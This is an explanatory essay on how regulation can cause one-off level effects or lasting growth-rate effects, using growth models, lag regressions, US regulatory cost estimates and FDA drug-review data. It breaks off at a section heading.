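# Level effects and growth-rate effects of regulation in fast-moving industries

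## One-off delay and lasting slowdown: definitions and a simple model

A regulation has what economists call a level effect if it sets an industry's technology back once, after which progress resumes at its old yearly rate. It has a growth-rate effect if it lowers the yearly rate of improvement for as long as it stays in force, so that the industry falls further behind where it would otherwise have been every year. A safety test that delays every new car model by six months has a level effect, provided that carmakers keep designing at the same speed. A rule that permanently ties up a tenth of the industry's engineers may have a growth-rate effect, depending on how research builds on earlier research.

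The terms "level effect" and "growth effect" come from the theory of economic growth. In *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), the economist Robert Lucas defined growth effects as changes in the slope of an economy's long-run path, and level effects as changes that raise or lower the path without changing its slope. He complained that even sophisticated writers confused the two. For example, economists had credited the removal of trade barriers with several episodes of rapid growth in poor countries, but the standard theory of the time allowed only a one-time gain. The claim that "regulation slows innovation" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean either a one-off delay or a lasting slowdown.

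Rules can also speed up some innovation. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's *Regulation and Innovation*, an evidence review written for Britain's innovation agency, reports that compliance diverts time and money from other inventive work, but that broad requirements can also push firms to develop new products to meet them. The simplest growth models treat a rule only as a burden, so they leave out this second effect.

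### Two lines on a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a technology that improves by the same percentage every year follows a straight line. The slope of the line is the technology's growth rate, g. A level effect shifts the line down or, equivalently, to the right, and the new line runs parallel to the old one. A growth-rate effect lowers the slope from the day the rule takes effect, so the gap between the new line and the old one keeps widening.

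A delay of d years therefore lowers the logarithm of the level by g × d. US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, and at that pace a one-year delay leaves the level about 2 percent lower than it would have been. If a technology's capability quadruples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and a one-year delay leaves the technology with a quarter of the capability it would have had. The lag is one year in both cases, and the lag is what matters to a patient waiting for a drug. For a firm whose foreign competitors escape the rule, the ratio of their capability to its own matters more, and in a fast-moving industry even a short lag makes that ratio large.

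If a rule cuts the growth rate by a share s, then after t years the technology has reached the level it would otherwise have reached in (1 − s) × t years, so it lags by s × t years. A 10 percent slowdown therefore puts the technology about five weeks behind after one year, one year behind after a decade and five years behind after half a century. A one-off delay of a year leaves it further behind than this for the first ten years and less far behind after that, so someone who cared only about the next five years should prefer the slowdown.

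Level effects can also arrive gradually, in which case the two-line picture is misleading. Lucas considered an economy that removes an inefficiency that reduces its output by 5 percent, which he thought was an enormous amount. If the gain arrives over ten years, growth is half a percentage point higher for that decade and then falls back. Someone with data from only that decade would mistake the level effect for a lasting change in the growth rate.

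Level effects can be large. Jones estimates that they account for more than 80 percent of the growth in US income per person since the 1950s. Americans stayed in school longer, a rising share of them worked in research, and falling discrimination let more people do the work they were good at. All of these changes have limits. Population growth, the only source in his model that can continue forever, contributed just 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth.

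### Reviews in a product cycle

Many industries advance in generations of products. Suppose a firm needs T months to develop each generation, each generation improves on the last by the same factor, and a regulator reviews each one for w months before sale. The review's effect on the pace of improvement depends on whether the firm can work on the next generation during the review.

A review is parallel if development of the next generation can start while the current one is under review. Suppose development takes twelve months and review takes three. The first generation goes on sale in month 15 instead of month 12, the second in month 27 instead of month 24, and the tenth in month 123 instead of month 120. Every product is three months late, but the growth rate is unchanged. In general, a parallel review of length w delays each generation by w, and the delays do not accumulate.

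In a blocking review, the firm has to wait for the verdict before it starts on the next generation. The first generation still arrives in month 15, but the second arrives in month 30 and the tenth in month 150, two and a half years late. Generations now come every T + w months instead of T, which cuts the growth rate by the fraction w/(T + w), here 3/15 or 20 percent.

The formula makes short cycles much more vulnerable than long ones, since the same wait takes a bigger bite out of a quick cycle.

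| Time to develop a generation | Growth lost to a 1-month blocking review | To a 3-month review | To a 12-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 2 years | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 1 year | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| 6 months | 14% | 33% | 67% |

If the technology that quadruples every year does so by doubling with each six-month generation, a one-month blocking review of each generation lowers the yearly factor from 4 to about 3.3. After three years the technology has improved 35-fold instead of 64-fold. A parallel review of the same length leaves it one month late throughout, or about 11 percent below the level it would have reached without review.

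Real reviews seldom fit either type exactly. Often only some of the work on the next generation can continue during the review, and then w is just the part of the wait that delays the work. For example, a three-month review that idles the design team for one month counts as w = 1.

The formula also assumes that each generation brings a fixed improvement, however long the firm has waited. This overstates the slowdown where progress comes partly from outside the firm. Suppliers keep making better components and scientists keep publishing during the review, so the next generation can improve by more. If all the progress came from outside, even a blocking review would not change the long-run slope, because products would come out less often but each would be a bigger improvement.

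For parallel reviews, the error can run the other way. The engineers who answer the regulator's questions may otherwise have been designing the next product, so the review lengthens T itself. Even if it never formally blocks anything, the review then acts as a proportional burden, meaning that it takes a constant share of research resources. Under the product-cycle formula, this would be a permanent slowdown, but whether growth actually slows permanently depends on how past research affects later research.

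### The stock of technology and the flow of innovation

An industry's technology is the stock of everything it knows how to do at a given date. The innovation flow is what the industry adds to that stock in a year, such as new drugs or designs. Researchers who study regulation usually have data on the flow. For example, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) estimates that French labour rules lower innovation by about 5.4 percent.

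A permanent fall in the flow of new designs can be a level effect as well as a growth-rate effect. An industry with 1,000 designs that grows at 2 percent a year adds 20 designs in the next year. If a rule has reduced its stock to 965 designs but has no other lasting effect, the industry still grows at 2 percent and adds 19.3. Its flow stays 3.5 percent below what it would have been without the rule, although its growth rate is unchanged. Under a growth-rate effect, the percentage shortfall would widen every year. Distinguishing the two effects therefore requires comparing the flow with and without the rule at more than one date.

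Whether the shortfall widens depends on how the existing stock affects new discoveries. Economists write this down as an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of technology, dA/dt is the yearly flow of additions to it, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: if λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. The exponent φ carries the argument. When φ is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive. When it is negative, past discoveries get in the way, because people have already found the easy things. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

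g = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

### Where a burden on research slows growth for ever

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, set both exponents to 1. He argued that an engineer today gets more done than one with the same schooling a century ago because today's engineer can draw on the design problems solved since then. With φ = 1, the stock A drops out of the growth equation, leaving g = δL, so growth is proportional to the number of researchers.

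Now suppose a rule permanently takes up 10 percent of research effort. Growth falls by 10 percent, from 2.0 to 1.8 percent a year, and stays there as long as the rule is in force. The gap between the level with the rule and the level without it keeps widening, to about 2 percent after ten years and 18 percent after a hundred.

The result holds only if φ is exactly 1. Romer acknowledged this, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model", and said that whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question. He kept the assumption because it simplified the algebra and because he saw no sign in recent history that they were petering out.

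### Where the same burden lowers only the level

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Charles Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since 1950, from under 200,000 to almost a million. If productivity growth were proportional to the number of researchers, it should also have risen about fivefold, but it showed no upward trend. In a companion paper, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones proposed a version of Romer's model that fits these facts, with φ below 1.

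When φ is below 1, the stock A stays in the denominator of the growth equation. As technology advances, each further percentage point of improvement takes more researchers than the last. Growth can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction rise at the same pace. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, that requires λn = (1 − φ)g, so the long-run growth rate is

g* = λn / (1 − φ)

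This expression contains the growth rate of the number of researchers but not the number itself, so a one-time cut of 10 percent in research effort cannot change long-run growth. Right after the cut, ideas arrive more slowly, and the stock of ideas falls behind its old path. But a smaller stock means that researchers have used up fewer of the available improvements, so each proportional gain is easier to find than it would have been. Growth gradually returns to its old rate. The stock stays below its old path, because in the long run A is proportional to L raised to the power λ/(1 − φ).

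For the American economy as a whole, Jones's 2021 paper puts φ at roughly −2 if λ is 1. A 10 percent cut then multiplies the level of technology by 0.9 to the power of one third, or 0.965, so technology ends up about 3.5 percent lower than it would have been, and growth returns to 2.0 percent.

The surge in researchers is strong evidence against φ = 1, since it is hard to think of anything that could have cancelled out a fivefold rise. Jones's other 1995 test is weaker. He noted that economists had by then proposed at least ten determinants of long-run growth, including "regulatory pressure", and that many of these had shifted a great deal over the decades. Yet a trend line fitted to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 predicts the 1987 figure to within about 5 percent. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, found similarly steady growth over a longer span,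 at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. These data are too noisy to show that no rule has ever had a lasting effect on American growth. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between the two periods of the 1995 test runs from −1.7 to +1.9 percentage points, so the test could not detect a slowdown of 0.2 points like the one in the worked example.

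Permanent growth-rate effects return in a family of models by Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others, which Jones (1998) sets out in *Growth*. In these models, the number of product lines grows with the population, so research effort per line stays constant even as the total rises. This explains why more researchers have not meant faster growth. Within each line φ is still 1, so a burden that takes a tenth of everyone's research time slows growth permanently.

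These models require the number of product lines to grow at exactly the same rate as the population. If it grows more slowly, the models again predict ever-rising growth, and if it grows faster, the long-run growth rate again depends only on population growth. The models also require φ = 1 within each line, but Jones reviews direct evidence from case studies of crops, medical treatments, computer chips and individual firms, and almost all the estimates of φ are below 1. The gap between φ and 1 ranges from about 0.2 for chips, where maintaining the pace of improvement has taken ever more researchers, to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

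The evidence favours level effects, at least for a one-time burden, but for some technologies the level effect is large. With λ = 1, a 10 percent cut in research effort eventually leaves the level 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been if φ = 0, and 41 percent lower if φ = 0.8, the estimate for chips.

### How long recovery takes

The growth equation also gives the speed of recovery. Its two moving parts are L, which grows at rate n, and A, which grows at rate g, so the growth rate itself changes in proportion to λn − (1 − φ)g. Put g* in place of λn/(1 − φ) and this becomes

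dg/dt = (1 − φ) g (g* − g)

Close to the long-run path, the gap between actual and normal growth shrinks at a rate of (1 − φ)g a year. With φ = −2 and g = 2 percent, it shrinks by 6 percent a year. The exact formula in Jones's appendix gives about 12 years for growth to get halfway back from 1.8 to 2.0 percent.

Twelve years is a long time in politics, and for much of it the two theories are hard to tell apart.

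| Years after a 10% cut in research effort | Shortfall in technology if φ = 1 | Shortfall if φ = −2 | Growth rate if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.85% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.89% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.94% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 1.99% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 3.5% | 2.00% |

After a decade the shortfalls differ by half a percentage point, too little for any statistical agency to measure. Atkeson (2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which outcomes over about twenty years depend little on the parameters that determine the long run. Temple (2003), in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, goes further, arguing that economists' traditional emphasis on the long run is often misguided because it gives too much weight to knife-edge assumptions such as φ = 1. That seems right for judging a rule in a slow-moving industry over ten or twenty years. The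 transition between two long-run paths has been studied less than the paths themselves, and Kiema (2026) observes that for many important models nobody had worked it out.

This excuse is weaker for faster-growing industries. Recovery runs at (1 − φ)g, so an industry that grows ten times as fast recovers its growth rate ten times as fast, if φ is the same. With φ = 0.8 and growth of 2 percent a year, the growth rate would take nearly 190 years to get halfway back. Chip density grew at about 35 percent a year for decades, and at that rate, with the same φ, getting halfway back would take about 11 years. For a technology that quadruples every year, it would take less than three.

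The "if" matters, however, because one reason some industries move fast is that their φ is closer to 1, which also slows recovery. For chips, the faster growth and the higher φ nearly cancel, which is why their 11 years is close to the 12 years in the economy-wide example. Along the long-run path, (1 − φ)g equals λn, so recovery is quick only where research effort grows quickly. To quadruple every year, an industry with φ = 0.8 has to increase its research effort by about a third each year, while one with φ = 0 would have to quadruple it.

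An industry that recovers quickly reaches its full loss sooner and then runs parallel to its old path, but the loss is the same size. The loss can also be expressed as a lag. On the long-run path, the level of technology depends only on the size of the research effort, so an industry that has lost a tenth of its effort is at the level its old path had reached when effort was a tenth smaller. If effort grows at 6 percent a year, the lag is about 21 months. If it grows by a third a year, the lag is between four and five months. For the quadrupling technology with φ = 0.8, that lag is equivalent to a level 41 percent lower.

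These effects change when machines do some of the research. Jones considers an economy in which capital takes over a share α of the tasks in producing ideas. More output pays for more machines, which find more ideas, and this feedback shrinks the effective gap between φ and 1 by α. The same burden then lowers the long-run level by more, and growth takes longer to recover. If α reaches the size of the original gap, there is no steady growth rate to return to. Growth speeds up without limit, and a delay of a fixed number of months produces an ever larger ratio between the levels with and without the delay.

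So far the burden has arrived once and stayed the same size. Suppose instead that regulators add new requirements every year and remove none (a ratchet), and that each year's additions take a further 1 percent of the remaining research time. Useful research effort then grows at 5 percent a year instead of 6. In the example with φ = −2, long-run growth drops from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent and stays there while the tightening continues. A ratchet causes a lasting slowdown even where φ is far below 1. A rule that slows the yearly growth of something research depends on, such as computing capacity, does the same, but a one-time loss of a fixed share of it does not.

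## How to tell the two apart in data

Climate economists also have to tell level effects from growth-rate effects when they study heat. A hot year might spoil one harvest, after which a country returns to its old path, or it might weaken investment and leave the country behind for good. In *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, Dell, Jones and Olken (2012) separated the two by relating each year's growth to that year's temperature and to the temperatures of earlier years, called lags. The same test works for rules.

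Let R(t) be 1 in a year when a rule is in force and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rule changes the level of an industry's technology by β percent while it is in force, and changes the yearly growth rate by γ percentage points. If g is the normal growth rate, growth in year t is

growth(t) = g + γR(t) + β[R(t) − R(t−1)]

The β term matters only in a year when the rule starts or stops. Collecting the terms gives the version that economists estimate:

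growth(t) = g + (β + γ)R(t) − βR(t−1)

The coefficients on this year's rule and last year's rule sum to γ, the growth-rate effect. If the rule has only a level effect, γ is zero and the two coefficients are equal and opposite.

Suppose an industry normally grows at 10 percent a year. Rule A lowers its level by 5 percent (β = −5, γ = 0), and rule B lowers its growth by one percentage point (β = 0, γ = −1). Each rule takes effect in year 1.

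| | Rule A, kept | Rule B, kept | Rule A, repealed after one year | Rule B, repealed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Growth in year 2 | 10% | 9% | 15% | 10% |
| Growth in year 3 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Shortfall after five years | 5 points | 5 points | none | 1 point |

If the government keeps both rules, the full loss from rule A comes in the first year, and the loss from rule B grows to match it in the fifth. If the government repeals both after a year, the industry recovers what it lost to rule A but never regains the point it lost to rule B.

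The last column can mislead when a rule is temporary. A one-year ban on research would look like rule B, because growth would drop during the ban and not rebound afterward. The regression would show a growth-rate effect, although the industry had suffered only a one-off delay. The coefficient γ therefore describes what a rule would do if it stayed in force.

### Two readings of the same lags

Dell and colleagues ran the test on 125 countries between 1950 and 2003. With one lag in the equation, growth in poor countries was 1.6 percentage points lower in a year 1°C warmer than usual and 0.5 points higher the year after. That makes β about −0.5 and γ about −1.1, so roughly a third of the damage reversed. The sum of the temperature coefficients stayed close to −1 in most versions with five or ten lags, and they concluded that the damage looked more like a growth-rate effect. With ten lags of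 both temperature and rainfall, the sum shrank to −0.86 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, interpreted the same numbers as a level effect. They argued that if heat slowed growth by weakening a country's institutions, the institutions would still be weak a year later and growth would still be low. Instead, growth was higher. The rebound shows that some of the damage was temporary, but not that all of it was. In their own estimates, on a similar set of countries, the rebound was about as large as the initial loss.

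They also fitted 800 versions of the equation to part of the data and scored each on how well it predicted the rest. Many versions predicted equally well, including some that left temperature out. The best growth-rate versions implied that warming would change world output in 2100 by anywhere from −84 to +359 percent, while the best level versions implied a change of −8.5 to +1.8 percent. A small error in γ compounds every year, so data that give a fairly precise estimate of a level effect can leave a growth-rate effect almost unknown.

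### Why rules are harder to study than weather

Temperature varies from year to year, so the test has many changes to use. Most rules take effect once and stay in force. For a rule like that, R(t) − R(t−1) differs from zero in a single year, so the estimate of β depends on one observation. The estimate of γ is average growth after the rule minus average growth before it, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two periods.

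Short data series make the two effects harder to tell apart. Suppose an economy's growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, independently each year. An economist would need about 800 years of data both before and after a rule to detect a slowdown of 0.2 points, using the usual standard that the estimate be twice its standard error. Slowdowns are easier to detect in fast-moving industries. If an industry grows at 35 percent a year with a typical scatter of ten points, detecting a slowdown of a tenth (3.5 points) takes about 65 years of data on each side of the rule, and detecting a slowdown of a fifth (7 points) takes about 16.

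More data would not help if growth recovers slowly. The sum of the coefficients up to a ten-year lag measures how much slower the industry is growing ten years after the rule arrived. In the American example with φ = −2, where a rule takes a tenth of research effort, growth is still 0.11 points below normal after ten years. Even a perfect estimate with ten lags would therefore show a slowdown of that size, although the true long-run effect is zero.

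Rules may also arrive just as an industry's opportunities run out, as some economists believe happened in drug discovery. The regression estimate of the rule's effect then includes a decline that was already coming. The same problem can arise with whole economies. Congress created several major regulatory agencies around 1970, shortly before American productivity growth slowed, and many observers connected the two. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution pointed out at a Boston Fed conference that the 1970s also brought a commodities boom and an oil embargo, and that no thorough empirical work had established the case against regulation.

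The usual remedy is to compare with a country or industry that went through the same shocks but wasn't subject to the rule. For example, the Canadian province of British Columbia adopted a regulatory budget, which limits the total stock of rules, in 2001. In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Coffey and McLaughlin (2022) estimated that the province's growth rate then rose by about 25 percent relative to other provinces, which would turn 2 percent a year into 2.5. But the province acted after a decade of poor growth, and places that reform after a bad decade often do better in the next one anyway.

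Comparing a regulated industry or country with an unregulated one can also mislead. If researchers leave the regulated industry for the comparison industry, the gap between the two exaggerates the harm, because the comparison industry gains from the move. If foreign firms had been building on the regulated country's inventions, the slowdown spreads to the comparison country and the gap understates the harm. A regulated country can also keep pace by importing technology, so its growth may recover even where the rule has slowed the world's progress.

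### Estimates for the whole American economy

The best-known estimates of a lasting slowdown cover all federal regulation together. Dawson and Seater (2008), in a draft of *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force. The Code grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. Dawson and Seater estimated that the added regulation had cut output growth by about one percentage point a year, leaving output in 2005 at 56 percent of what it would otherwise have been. In the published version (Dawson and Seater 2013), the estimate rose to about two points.

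Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, used RegData, a database that counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" and uses machine learning to assign them to industries.

| Study | Measure of regulation | Period | Estimated loss of yearly output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, draft | Pages of federal rules | 1949–2005 | 1 point |
| Dawson and Seater, published | Pages of federal rules | 1949–2005 | 2 points |
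| Dawson's extension | Pages of federal rules | 1949–2016 | 1.4 points |
| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto | Restrictive words, by industry | 1977–2012 | 0.8 points |

Both sets of authors built their equations on models from Peretto's family, which allow for a permanent slowdown from the start.

The estimate that federal regulation lowered annual US growth by two percentage points is hard to believe. Compounded over 56 years, it implies that the American economy would have been about three times as large in 2005 if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. Jones found that US income per person grew slightly faster from 1950 to 1994 than from 1870 to 1929, before most federal regulation existed. If regulation took two points off growth, something else must have added about two points over the same decades.

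The method also has weaknesses. In Dawson and Seater's equation, the logarithm of productivity equals a constant, plus a slope multiplied by the number of years since the start, plus some shorter-run effects. The slope depends on the page count, so if the page count rises in the fiftieth year, the equation lowers the slope for all fifty years. Predicted productivity then drops at once by fifty years' worth of lost growth, unless the shorter-run terms offset it. Peretto's original model contains no regulation, so Dawson and Seater had to approximate regulation's role with flexible curves. Their search allowed up to 46 parameters, and the version they chose for productivity used 23, with only 57 yearly observations.

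Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, revised the data and extended them to 2016, and his best version of the model used only 15 parameters. The estimated drag on productivity growth fell by half, from about two percentage points a year to one. In the original estimates, the drag eased during the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, but in the new ones it grew. Dawson took this as stronger evidence that regulation had contributed to the slowdown. But the pattern reversed when the sample grew by a fifth, so the estimates are a fragile basis for explaining any particular decade.

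### How a ratchet turns level effects into a slowdown

These estimates would make more sense if the slowdown came from the steady arrival of new rules. Suppose each new rule permanently lowers the level of technology by 0.1 percent, and regulators add ten rules every year without removing any. Each rule has only a level effect, but together they reduce annual growth by about one percentage point. If regulators stop adding rules, growth returns to normal but the accumulated loss remains. If the slowdown came instead from the rules already in force, growth would stay low until regulators removed some of them.

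The lag test can miss a ratchet like this. Let R now stand for the number of rules. If regulators add the same number every year, R(t) − R(t−1) never changes, so the loss is the same every year and the regression includes it in normal growth, g. If the stock of rules instead grows by a constant percentage, the ratchet looks like a growth-rate effect. The federal page count grew by 3.5 percent a year on average. At that steady rate, each year's new pages are about 3.4 percent of the total, so a pure level effect of β per page produces the same data as a growth-rate effect of 0.034β per page. The test can distinguish the two effects only when rulemaking comes in bursts and pauses.

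The number of pages of US regulation grew more slowly in the 1980s and fell for three years running in the 1990s. Productivity growth recovered during those decades, as a simple ratchet would predict. But productivity growth slowed again from the early 2000s, and the slowdown continued while page growth fell towards historical lows.

To explain this, Dawson turned to a stronger version of the argument, from Mandel and Carew (2013), in which rules interact. Each new rule may conflict with those already in force, so it adds a greater burden than the last. Ten rules form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Mandel comparing rules to pebbles in a stream. One pebble does nothing, but a hundred can dam the stream, and no single pebble is to blame. On this view, every rule could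 pass its own cost-benefit test while the total did great harm. Dawson conceded that his model might not capture such an effect. The argument is plausible, but it can explain a slowdown whether rulemaking is fast or slow, so totals for one country can hardly refute it.

### What critics find, and what counting misses

If accumulated rules were slowing the economy, the industries with the most rules should have slowed the most. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested this with RegData. They studied business dynamism, the rate at which firms open and close and workers move between jobs. New businesses fell from 13.7 percent of American businesses in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession. They found no significant link between the decline in dynamism and federal rules, because dynamism had fallen in lightly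 and heavily regulated industries alike. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects or for rules that bind an industry's suppliers.

The null result is good evidence against one popular form of the ratchet argument, but it does not settle whether rules slow innovation, because the study measures dynamism rather than technical progress and covers only federal rules. Tabarrok accepted, in reply to a reader of the blog post, that regulation could act like a tax, making an industry smaller without making it less dynamic. The null result is therefore compatible with large level effects.

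Results also depend heavily on the measure of regulation. In *Regulation, Jobs, and Economic Growth*, Sinclair and Vesey (2012) used the budgets of regulatory agencies and found macroeconomic effects indistinguishable from zero. Beard and colleagues (2011) had used similar data and methods but found markedly different results. Agency budgets may be a better guide to enforcement than page counts, but they leave out most of what firms spend on compliance.

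Page counts are an imperfect measure of regulation. A short ban can cost more than a thousand pages of technical definitions, and a rule that grants exemptions makes the code longer even though it loosens regulation. Dawson and Seater also looked for data on how vigorously agencies enforced their rules and found nothing usable. Page counts can also miss large changes in regulation. In Dawson and Seater's figures, an index of regulation that OECD economists built for seven industries, including airlines, railways and trucking, fell 66 percent between 1978 and 1998, while the three parts of the federal code that cover highways, shipping and transportation shrank by less than 2 percent, from 8,400 pages to 8,261.

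Counting restrictive words improves on this, because it ignores text that requires nothing and can track industries separately. But the count still depends on drafting style. A rule with ten conditions counts once if they all follow a single "must", but ten times if each is a separate sentence with its own "must". Errors like these, if random, push the estimated effect of regulation towards zero, so they could hide a real effect in studies like Goldschlag and Tabarrok's. Goldschlag and Tabarrok checked for measurement error and found that it did not change their result.

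The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warned that economy-wide estimates built on a regulation index face "conceptual and methodological hurdles", according to The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019). Comparisons between countries more often find that regulation does harm, but they cover much larger differences in rules. Goldschlag and Tabarrok note that starting a simple firm costs 4.6 times yearly income per person in the Dominican Republic, but only 0.5 percent of yearly income per person in the United States.

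The studies agree that little can be inferred about any particular rule from the total number of rules. A page count gives the same weight to a page that requires an annual report and a page that imposes a blocking review, although the review can slow improvement far more.

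## Waiting for approval: drugs and medical devices

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This wait is one of the easiest regulatory burdens to isolate, because the FDA's approval letters give the dates when it received and approved each application.

Before the wait for approval begins, a company tests a compound in the laboratory, runs three phases of trials on people, and updates the FDA after each stage. It then files a new drug application. According to *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process*, the review has six main steps, including studying the trial results, settling the product label and inspecting the factories. The FDA normally starts only when it has the whole application, but in a rolling review it reads each part as the company finishes it.

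In 1938 Congress first required a safety review before a drug could be sold. Over the next two decades reviews took seven months on average, according to Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), and by the late 1950s companies were launching more than 50 new drugs a year. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs then fell steeply, mostly for reasons other than the wait for approval. The wait also grew, reaching a median of 29 months by 1987, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians.

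Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, traced what later happened to all 1,355 new drugs, biologics, and gene and cell therapies that the agency approved between 1980 and 2022. The agency gives priority review to drugs that promise a significant improvement in treatment and standard review to most others.

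| Period of approval | Median review, all drugs (months) | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | 26.6 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| 1992–1997 | 18.5 | 22.9 | 12.1 |
| 1997–2002 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| 2007–2012 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| 2012–2017 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2017–2022 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

These figures run from first submission to approval, so they include any months a company spent answering questions or repeating a trial. They also leave out drugs that were never approved. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 867 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, of which 37 percent had not won approval by September 2000.

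### The drug lag

The 2026 opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* recounts how the pharmacologist William Wardell documented what he called the "drug lag" in 1974. New drugs were reaching American patients later than patients in other rich countries.

Launch dates alone are a poor measure of the lag, since a British company would naturally launch its drugs in Britain first. To avoid this problem, Grabowski and Vernon counted only drugs that were discovered in American laboratories and had reached the British market. Of the 57 such drugs that arrived in Britain between 1960 and 1962, 38 had gone on sale in the United States in an earlier year, and 6 reached the United States later or had not reached it at all. Of the 28 that arrived between 1972 and 1974, 8 had been on sale in the United States first, and 18 reached it later or had not reached it at all. Some of the drugs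 not yet sold in the United States may not have had time to arrive before the count.

Companies moved research abroad as well as launches. Fifteen large American firms ran virtually all of their first human tests in the United States before 1966, but about half of them abroad by 1974. The FDA was unwilling to accept foreign trial data, so a company that tested abroad had to repeat the work at home. Testing abroad first still let it repeat only the trials of drugs that had succeeded.

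The drug lag measures how much longer one country waits for new drugs than another. It is a poor measure of the pace of discovery, because the same multinational firms supplied both markets. Americans could have waited years longer than the British for new drugs even if discovery worldwide had not slowed.

The American drug lag later reversed. In the 1980s, 2 to 3 percent of new drugs went on sale first in the United States; by 1998, 60 percent did. In 2020 the median review took 244 days in the United States and 426 in the European Union, according to *Changes in the Review Period of Drug Application and a Drug Lag*, a study of drug reviews in South Korea. Blankart, Naci and Chandra (2022), in *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany*, compared 599 medicines that either country approved between 2004 and 2018. Americans could get 92 percent of them and Germans 80 percent, and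 Germany's approvals came a median of four months later.

Europe has also been catching up on drug launches. Büssgen and Stargardt (2022), in *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets*, measured the time between a drug's first launch anywhere in the world and its launch in each country. The delay fell from 37.2 months in 2000 to 11.8 in 2017, although there was less time to observe long delays for drugs from the later years.

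### The 1992 user-fee law

American drug reviews sped up after Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Until then, taxpayers alone had paid for reviews, and by the late 1980s the FDA lacked the money to keep up with applications. The act charged companies a fee for each drug they submitted, which rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016. Companies also paid yearly fees for each factory and each product on the market. The product fee rose from $6,000 to $144,450 over the same period.

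In return, the agency accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide priority applications within six months and standard ones within ten. Since 2012 the review period for new drugs has started two months after submission, so in practice the deadlines are eight and twelve months. The median waits for 2017–2022 match these figures exactly, which suggests that the deadlines now largely determine how long applicants wait.

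The median wait fell to 17 months within two years of the law. Shortening the queue should bring a one-time burst of approvals. If companies submit 24 successful drugs a year and the wait falls from 27 months to 12, the agency approves 30 extra drugs while the queue shrinks, then goes back to approving 24 a year.

Actual approvals rose by more than that. The agency approved about 23 drugs a year before the law and 30 a year in the two decades after it, roughly 130 extra drugs over that period. The share of applications that eventually succeeded also rose, from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000, which on its own would raise approvals by a third. That share may have risen because companies submitted better drugs or because the agency became more lenient. Approvals rose again after 2012, to 45 a year, although the median wait had changed little since 2002. This increase came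 mainly from biologics, especially for cancer.

Critics feared that deadlines would let unsafe drugs through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. As an upper limit on the harm, they estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. Philipson and Sun estimated the gain at $18–31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

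The ceiling is too low because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* notes that the estimates also combine all classes of drugs and count only American sales. Still, even harm three times as large as the ceiling would be smaller than the lowest estimate of the gain. It is harder to say whether the drugs worked as well as before. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues argue that the evidence behind approvals weakened over the same decades, as Congress and the agency created faster routes to market for some drugs.

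### Why a steady queue costs a constant lag

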